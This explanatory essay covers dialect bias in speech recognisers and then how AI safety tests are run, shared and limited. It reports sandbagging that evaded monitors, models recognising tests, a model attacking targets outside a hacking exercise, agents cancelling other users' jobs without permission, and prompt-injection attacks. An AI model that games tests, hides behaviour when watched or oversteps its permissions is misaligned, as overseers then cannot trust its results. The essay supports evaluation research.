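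The researchers then checked whether unfamiliar words or grammar could explain the gap. At least 98% of the words that each group used were in the systems' vocabularies. The companies' language models were private, but three public ones found the Black speakers' words easier to predict than the white speakers' words. Finally, the researchers compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in exactly the same words:

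| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, so the systems were probably having trouble with pronunciation and rhythm. Grammar can also cause errors. According to Markl and McNulty, a 2020 study by Martin and Kevin Tang found that Google's system handled the habitual "be" poorly. But if pronunciation is most of the problem, a phone recognition test is well suited to finding it, provided enough speakers use African American English.

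One weakness of the 2020 comparison is that the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States. The interviews also came from separate projects, and one group of Black speakers had been recorded on cassette. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The interviews with Black speakers in Rochester, New York, came from the same project as those with the other Black speakers, but their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. The Rochester speakers also used the fewest features of African American English. Error rates were higher for speakers who used more of these features, which suggests that dialect matters more than race. However, only 13 speakers were from Rochester.

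Later researchers have found similar problems. Speech Technology's *Minorities More Vulnerable to Speech Recognition Inaccuracy* reports a study by Georgia Tech and Stanford University that tested three recognisers, including wav2vec 2.0. All three were significantly more accurate on Standard American English than on African American English, Spanglish or Chicano English. A type of network with one of the best TIMIT scores can therefore still be much less accurate on some dialects than on others. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) describes the gaps between standard and minority varieties of English as "enduring".

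### Whether TIMIT caused the gap

The *Datasets* chapter says, after its table of TIMIT's speakers, that racial bias in early recognisers is no surprise. Companies trained today's products mostly on other speech, so TIMIT is unlikely to have caused the errors in those products. Markl and McNulty say that companies such as Amazon and Google use very large private collections, including customers' voice commands and dictation. Outsiders can't check whether any company also used TIMIT, but its five hours of speech would make little difference to such a collection.

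The free recogniser DeepSpeech is easier to check because its makers listed their training data. Martin and Tang (2020) name four collections, including Switchboard, that total at least 3,816 hours. TIMIT isn't among them, and its five hours would have added only about 0.1%. DeepSpeech also made more errors on African American English than on mainstream American English, so a recogniser can have this problem without being trained on TIMIT.

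*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) provides direct evidence that training data matter. Researchers used a program that identifies dialects to select recordings, then gave an existing recogniser extra training on them. This reduced the gap between African American English and mainstream American English by 38.9%. Most of the gap remained, perhaps because the recogniser needed more of this speech or because something else also contributed.

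Companies may have lacked recordings of this speech for commercial reasons. Their customers are not a cross-section of the public, so recordings of them will leave some groups out. Markl and McNulty also repeat a story about a former Apple researcher who asked in 2015 why African American English was not a priority. The researcher's supervisor replied that Apple's products were for "the premium market". This is one person's account of one conversation, but it suggests that better tests alone might not have changed the company's priorities.

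TIMIT could still have had an indirect influence. Koenecke told Built In that the shortage of Black speakers in training data goes back to early collections such as Switchboard. Texas Instruments made Switchboard too, and again sought speakers from different regions without making race a priority. There is no good evidence on whether the company repeated TIMIT's approach or the people who planned the two collections had the same assumptions.

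It is much clearer that TIMIT in its usual form could not reveal the gap. Markl and McNulty argue that when a benchmark leaves out a group of speakers, researchers don't notice errors on that group's speech, and those errors don't lower a system's score. Including the group is not enough if researchers publish only an average. Koenecke and colleagues' two main error rates average 27%, and readers who saw only that number would probably have blamed the errors on the difficulty of recognizing conversation.

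Better tests might have exposed the gap in the 1990s but would not necessarily have closed it. Since the 2020 study, researchers have measured the gap repeatedly and reduced it in at least one recogniser, yet it persists. To close it, someone also has to collect the missing speech, and companies have to decide that the improvement is worth paying for.

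## How some AI safety tests are becoming standards

Developers now publish safety test results with most major AI models, and a few tests appear in more than one company's results. None of them is as standard in AI safety as TIMIT was in phone recognition. Each company chooses most of its own tests, and when two companies use the same one, they often measure different things with it.

### From a prompt to a decision

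A safety evaluation suite is a set of tests that a developer or government uses to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves harmfully. In each test, the tester gives the model a question to answer or a task to carry out by running programs or using websites. A person, a program that checks for an exact answer, or a second AI model with a list of criteria then scores the result. Finally, somebody decides what the scores mean for the model's release.

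Developers report the results in a system card, which they publish with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simple test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The score is the share of attempts in which the model's final message does not mention that the tool was unavailable. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

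The search test measures harmful behaviour, meaning what a model does when it could act well or badly. Other tests measure dangerous ability, meaning what a model could do for somebody who wanted to cause harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has one part on behaviour related to malicious use and loss of control, and another on abilities with both good and harmful uses, in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and manipulation.

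Refusing a harmful request is usually the right answer in a behaviour test, but in an ability test it hides what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that refusals were lowering the model's scores on some biology tests, so the company took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model seemed able to avoid detection by monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

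Companies compare test results with thresholds set in advance. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon.

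One of Anthropic's tests for the CB-1 threshold consists of two long tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus. The company treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that the model "may cross" the threshold. The result changed little, because the company had already decided to treat earlier models as if they had crossed it.

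The company relied more on human experts to decide whether the model had reached CB-2, a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. The experts did not always agree. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it zero.

Developers can also discount a worrying score. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second level of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores were too high to tell models apart) and the people being manipulated were simulated. Those are good reasons, but Anthropic judged them itself, and it wanted to release the model.

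### How many tests recur

Anthropic published its card on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI published the one for GPT-6 Astra two days later, so the two are fair to compare. The headings in the safety chapters of Anthropic's card name nine tests: CoBench, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, MASK, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena. OpenAI's card includes results from at least two of these, ExploitGym and SHADE-Arena. OpenAI also reported an ExploitBench score on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

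The companies also share two health tests, although Anthropic puts them in its chapter on general capabilities. The companies probably share one test of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, email or file.

| Test | Use in Anthropic's card | OpenAI's use |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Hacking ability | Hacking ability |
| ExploitGym | Hacking ability | Whether a model cheats on very hard problems |
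| SHADE-Arena | Ability to evade safeguards | How easily a monitor can detect what a model did |
| HealthBench | General ability | Health performance and safety |
| HealthBench Professional | General ability | Help for clinicians |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection test (probably shared) | Resistance to hidden instructions | Resistance to hidden instructions |

Companies can use the same name for tests that measure different things. ExploitGym is a set of hacking problems in which the model has to capture a "flag", a piece of hidden data. Anthropic uses it to measure how well a model can hack. OpenAI picked some of the hardest problems and added a second flag, a decoy, to the software that runs the test. A well-behaved model should leave the decoy alone. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3%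 of attempts. A high score in Anthropic's version and a high rate of decoy attacks in OpenAI's are both warnings, but they measure different behavior, so the results can't be combined to rank the two companies' models.

HealthBench scores can also depend on how a company calculates them. Graders check each answer against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI corrects for this on HealthBench Professional by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. A reader who compared the corrected score with another company's uncorrected score would underrate GPT-6 Astra by 3.5 points.

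Many of the other tests are internal. Anthropic ran most of its tests itself, and some need material that nobody else has. In CoBench, a model receives an old copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages and has to find the causes of faults that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use conversations representative of difficult ones from its own service. OpenAI warns against comparing most scores with those in its earlier cards, because its policies, graders and data keep changing.

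Tests do recur within a company. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the later model GPT-6.1 Terra, lists HealthBench, the ExploitGym decoys and several other tests from the September card.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses different headings. It has chapters on weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and its contents list names these risks but no individual test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The three companies agree more clearly on which dangers to test for than on how to test for them.

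A year earlier, companies' biology tests were somewhat similar, but their reports often left out details readers needed to compare them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against STREAM, a framework with 23 criteria for reporting such tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

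### A virology test that replaced an easier one

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 2024, was an early candidate for a standard test of hazardous knowledge. It has several thousand public multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because the questions cover knowledge related to weapons but are meant to leave out the most dangerous details. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random will get about 25%.

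The biology tests that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 no longer include WMDP, but they do include the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* also judges the VCT more informative than WMDP.

The VCT's questions cover practical problems in virology, and some include images. The model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements, for example, there are 32 possible selections, so a random one would be right about 3% of the time. According to Epoch AI, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

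Anthropic treats any score above that expert average as notable. Its recent models are far beyond it, and a change to the software that runs the test was enough to reverse the order of two of them:

| Model | Earlier version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 0.58 |

Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. The VCT is not saturated in the usual sense, because a model could still score much higher than 0.59. But its expert benchmark no longer distinguishes between the company's newest models, and the test has no second threshold to show when a higher score should change a decision.

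The VCT is spreading partly because SecureBio, which helped make it, uses it as one of four question-and-answer tests when examining a model before release. SecureBio also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which an outside test led to a change in the model.

Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for parts of dangerous viruses. SecureBio tests whether a model will help someone avoid these checks. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biology filters turned off, rarely refused to help. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

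Anthropic uses a SecureBio test on the same subject, probably the same test, to measure ability. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because its automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not. That flaw matters much less when the test is only used to check whether a model refuses, so the test may remain useful for measuring behaviour after it stops being useful for measuring ability.

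### Hacking tests and hidden instructions

ExploitBench may have reached its limit at about the time it became a shared test. On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had substantially outperformed Opus 5 on it, so the test could still separate those models. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it says scored 100%, leaving no room for a stronger model to score higher.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, keeps its prompt injection test hard by drawing the attacks from its regular "arenas", where people compete to mislead models. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two arenas held in 2026. The attacks are meant to make an AI agent do things such as steal data or spend money without permission.

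An attacker can keep trying, so the main score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts will succeed. It was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the score would be

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵,

which gives p as about 2.1% for the older model and 0.6% for the newer one. The true chance varies between scenarios, so these are rough figures, but they show how a small weakness grows when attackers can repeat themselves.

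OpenAI's internal tests leave less room to measure improvement. OpenAI has stopped using two older prompt injection tests because recent models saturated them. On two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% and 99.99% of attacks. New attacks from outside the company are therefore more informative, but once Gray Swan has collected them into a fixed set, developers can in principle train their models against it.

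### Time horizons and capability indexes

METR, a nonprofit research group, proposed a different kind of measure in its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model, records which ones the model completes, and fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them.

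This measure needs tasks that models still fail. When a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, researchers can't use the curve to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. For each new long task, skilled people must also spend many hours establishing how long it takes a human.

METR tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, and its findings were consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was still low. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's card for its next model also included a METR report. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used time horizons too. OpenAI cites the institute's work as suggesting that the horizon for tasks done without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Time horizons may therefore become a standard unit even if testers never agree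 on a standard set of tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has spread in a similar way. The research group Epoch AI devised it to combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who have taken different papers. In its usual form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

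where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The calculation finds the values that best fit all the results together. It can still rank models after one benchmark saturates, as long as others are hard enough.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, mainly to see whether its models are improving faster than before. It calculates the index from internal results and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Mythos 5 scored 159.46. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.20 to 169.00, which includes the other two scores, so the index is weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the three. OpenAI uses the same method with different measurements, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz,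 2026) lists its version as the OECI.

Anthropic needs broad measures like this partly because narrower ones have stopped working. Its models beat the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research, and it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

### AILuminate, Inspect and Petri

AILuminate looks the most like a traditional standard. MLCommons, an industry group that also runs speed tests for AI hardware, released the first full version in December 2024. The test covers twelve kinds of harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. The model being tested answers thousands of prompts, and a group of AI graders decides whether each answer breaks a written set of rules. MLCommons then compares the share of bad answers with that of reference models and gives a grade from "poor" to "excellent". It keeps many of the prompts secret so that developers can't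 train on them.

That first version tested only single prompts and answers, so it could not show how a model behaves over a long conversation or when it can use tools. AILuminate also does not appear in the contents list of Anthropic's card, where the sections on harmful requests have no named benchmark. A company that has its own test, based on its customers' actual problems, may see little reason to add a more general one.

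The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for running tests, in 2024. The user supplies a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. Inspect makes it easier for two laboratories to run the same test in the same way, but it doesn't specify which test to run, so they can also use it to run completely different ones.

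Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, automates much of the search for bad behaviour in AI models. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer". An AI "auditor" then invents the details, plays the user and simulates any tools the model tries to use. Another AI reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception. Petri covers many situations with little human effort, but the scores depend on the instructions, the auditor and the scoring model, so two laboratories using it may not get comparable results.

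Free testing tools can spread beyond the organizations that make them. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with an internal version of Inspect Petri, which combines the institute's own software with Anthropic's free tool. It gave the model difficult hacking problems in a simulated world. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500.

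Those numbers are hard to interpret for real use because GPT-6 Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found the same problem in its tests. In 50.6% of samples at the highest level of reasoning effort, the model wrote that it was being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo believes, partly for this reason, that low rates of bad behaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence either way.

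### Rules that require testing without naming a test

Laws and official guidance have so far done more to encourage testing in general than to promote any particular test.

| Route | Does it require testing? | Does it name a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Free tools such as Inspect and Petri | No | No, the user chooses |
| Repetition in system cards | No | Yes |
| Joint tests by government institutes | No | Yes, for each exercise |
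| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for the most capable general models | No |
| NIST's risk guidance | No | No |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes, by outsiders | No |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It doesn't specify which ones qualify. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. The Code describes several kinds of testing and generally calls for independent evaluators to do some of it, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests.

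The EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act can help a safety test spread without naming it. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for both, and as part of it hires outside evaluators, who bring their own tests.

In late 2024, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their tests included Cybench, a public set of hacking problems. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institutes' choice of Cybench did not require later developers to use it.

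NIST chose the test sentences for DARPA's speech contests, but it has a looser role in AI safety testing. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises organisations to measure the risks of their systems and document how they did it, but does not set a common test.

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing of leading developers. Compulsory testing would probably increase demand for the few organisations that already do it. SecureBio, METR, Gray Swan, Apollo Research and the UK institute would then have considerable influence over which tests become standard, especially if regulators accepted their existing methods instead of writing new ones.

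## What the common AI safety tests leave unmeasured

The EU's Code of Practice lists 13 abilities and 9 tendencies that developers should look for in their most capable models. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues checked how much of this list six well-known benchmarks cover. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all 194,955 benchmark questions by which abilities and tendencies each one tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's agreement with human experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

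| Ability or tendency in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Pursuing goals harmfully or seeking power | 15 |
| Operating independently | 5 |
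| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

A question can count in more than one row. The hallucination figure is less impressive than it looks, because more than four fifths of the questions behind it come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Any wrong answer to a factual question there counts as a hallucination, although the model may only lack the information.

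The zeros apply only to the six benchmarks studied, and only two of those were built to test for something like safety. These are the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The other four mainly test knowledge and reasoning. Prandi and colleagues' survey of company documents lists tests from SecureBio at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the six benchmarks don't include them. Anthropic has since used SHADE-Arena and CoBench to test for evading oversight and automating AI research. So the study shows that a regulator who relied on the most familiar benchmarks would learn almost nothing about these dangers, not that nobody tests for them.

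### Known risks, scored as pass or fail

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 170, or 81%, test only for known risks in predetermined ways. A typical example is a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards. Another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, and only two look for behaviour that nobody has foreseen. They sorted the tests by hand and say their counts indicate trends, but reclassifying a few disputed cases would not change the overall imbalance.

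They also found that 79% of the tests rely mainly on a pass rate, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less serious harm. A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

They illustrate it with refusal rates for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and the share of each topic in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column here applies their formula to their inputs. (The figures they print for violence and sexual content don't follow from it.)

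| Topic | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, yet it would answer about six times as many sexual requests. These numbers are rough because many real requests on a topic are milder than the ones in a test. They also don't account for severity, and one answer that helps somebody plan an attack could do more damage than thousands of obscene stories.

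The emphasis on familiar risks goes back to the early years of the field. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 25 published by the end of 2021, 14 were about social bias, mostly gender bias. Researchers tested for the failures they could see, because language models of that time could produce sexist sentences but could not hack into computers.

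### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety test may cover the right subject and still mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check for this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the scores on the same scale, and found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, as a single ability score.

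Next they ranked the models by ability and by their score on a safety test, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose there are five models, and the only difference between the rankings is that the top two swap places. Then Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

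| Test | Subject | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
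| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, pairs of ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68. A company could therefore expect to raise its TruthfulQA score just by building a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Where the correlation was negative, more capable models scored worse. For example, they were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

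The scoring rule can determine whether a test measures calibration separately from accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The correlation with accuracy was 0.20 for one measure of calibration, the root mean squared calibration error, but 0.96 for another, the Brier score, because a model can improve its Brier score by getting more answers right even if its confidence is no better calibrated.

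A high correlation can have several causes, however. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would raise both scores. Ren and colleagues partly checked this by testing base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70. The subject of a test can still matter when the correlation is high, because people benefit when a model repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. But a higher score on such a test is poor evidence that the developer did anything special about safety.

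Tests with the same label also often disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and found that those in the same safety group often ranked the models quite differently. A company therefore can't support a general claim about bias, for example, with one test. The disagreement doesn't prove that any of the tests is bad, since "bias" can reasonably mean several things.

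The bias test BBQ is a good example. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, and a biased model answers these with a stereotype. Others supply the information, so a model can do well on them through reading comprehension. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gives an order closer to their order on reasoning tests than to their order on other bias tests. They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

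Two other studies suggest that safety is more than one quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying ability explains 47% of the variation, while three explain 77%. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so an overall average could hide the fact that a model is safe mainly because it is unhelpful. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. This fits Ren and colleagues' results, in which scores on tests of moral and factual knowledge correlated with general ability but scores on tests of behaviour did not.

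### Agent tests that disagree

Tests of AI agents, which act by using software tools, aren't interchangeable either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three such tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, but next to last on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to hidden instructions. On R-Judge, where models judge records of what other agents did, it identified only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model.

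AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes. A model that tries to do harm and fails can therefore look as safe as one that refuses, which may partly explain why a weak model ranked first.

R-Judge's main score has a stranger flaw. The score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

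F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690 without reading any of them. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. Any claim that safety rises or falls with ability deserves suspicion if it is based on a handful of models.

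### Failures that appear only in groups

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, but most tests examine one model at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

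The agents were instructed to write a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%. Treating only those 27 would bring the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget.

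With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So subtracting a standard amount from a model's single-agent score would not predict how a team would behave.

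Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. The single agent's average advantage across the five models was 24 points, and it fell to 4 after the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. An AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgement. The explanation was weaker for the news task.

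Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager document the safety requirements. All the models were Anthropic's, and the researchers designed the tasks to force a conflict, so the size of the gap in ordinary work is unknown.

Agents that work for different people have other problems. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce. In one set, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The scores are percentages of the best possible result:

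| Model | One agent for everybody | Separate agents, with messages | Separate agents, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Paliskara and colleagues tested teams of agents, measuring usefulness more than safety. In the largest teams, most of Sonnet 5's agents never did anything. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5's agents never did. Trials with this interference usually had better overall results, so a test that scored only the group's output would have rewarded it. A test with one agent and one user could not have revealed the interference.

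The strongest argument for testing groups comes from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). In its experiments, nine agents choose between two services, one that can complete six jobs and one that can complete two. If each agent has a two-thirds chance of picking the larger service and they choose independently, they complete about 7.3 jobs on average. If they all follow the same cue, they all pick the same service and complete an average of about 4.7 jobs, even though each agent is still as likely to pick the larger service. The experiments found this kind of difference with real models. When all nine agents received the same random number instead of different ones, they chose each service about as often as before, but the group's results changed markedly. Copies of one model are likely to react alike, and testing a single copy would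 not show the consequences.

### Models that recognise a test

Any conclusion from a test depends on assumptions as well as on the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) writes this as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and a set of assumptions A together support an inference I. For example, to predict how well a program will classify new pictures, one usually assumes that the test pictures are independent of the program, that they resemble the new ones, and that there are enough of them. To draw a conclusion from a safety test, one must also assume that the model behaves during the test as it would in real use.

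A model that can tell when it is being tested may break that assumption. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of test cases, behaves badly in a share a of those, and behaves badly in a share b of the rest. The test will show a rate of

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

If a model's true rate of bad behaviour is 4%, but it always behaves well when it recognises a test, a tester will measure a rate of 2% if the model recognises half of the tests and 0.2% if it recognises 95% of them. Better test recognition alone would make the model seem ten times safer, even though its true rate of bad behaviour was still 4%.

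The first of these values for r is realistic, since about half of Apollo Research's samples from GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of effort included a mention of being tested. The true share may be higher, because a model's written output may omit things that affect its answer. Comparing samples with and without such a mention would help only a little, because the most obvious tests may also contain the strongest temptations.

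A test can also exaggerate the danger, since a model that believes a computer network is simulated might attack it more freely than it would a real one. In tests of ability, the worry is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which developers could train models to underperform on chosen tests, but this doesn't show that models do it unprompted.

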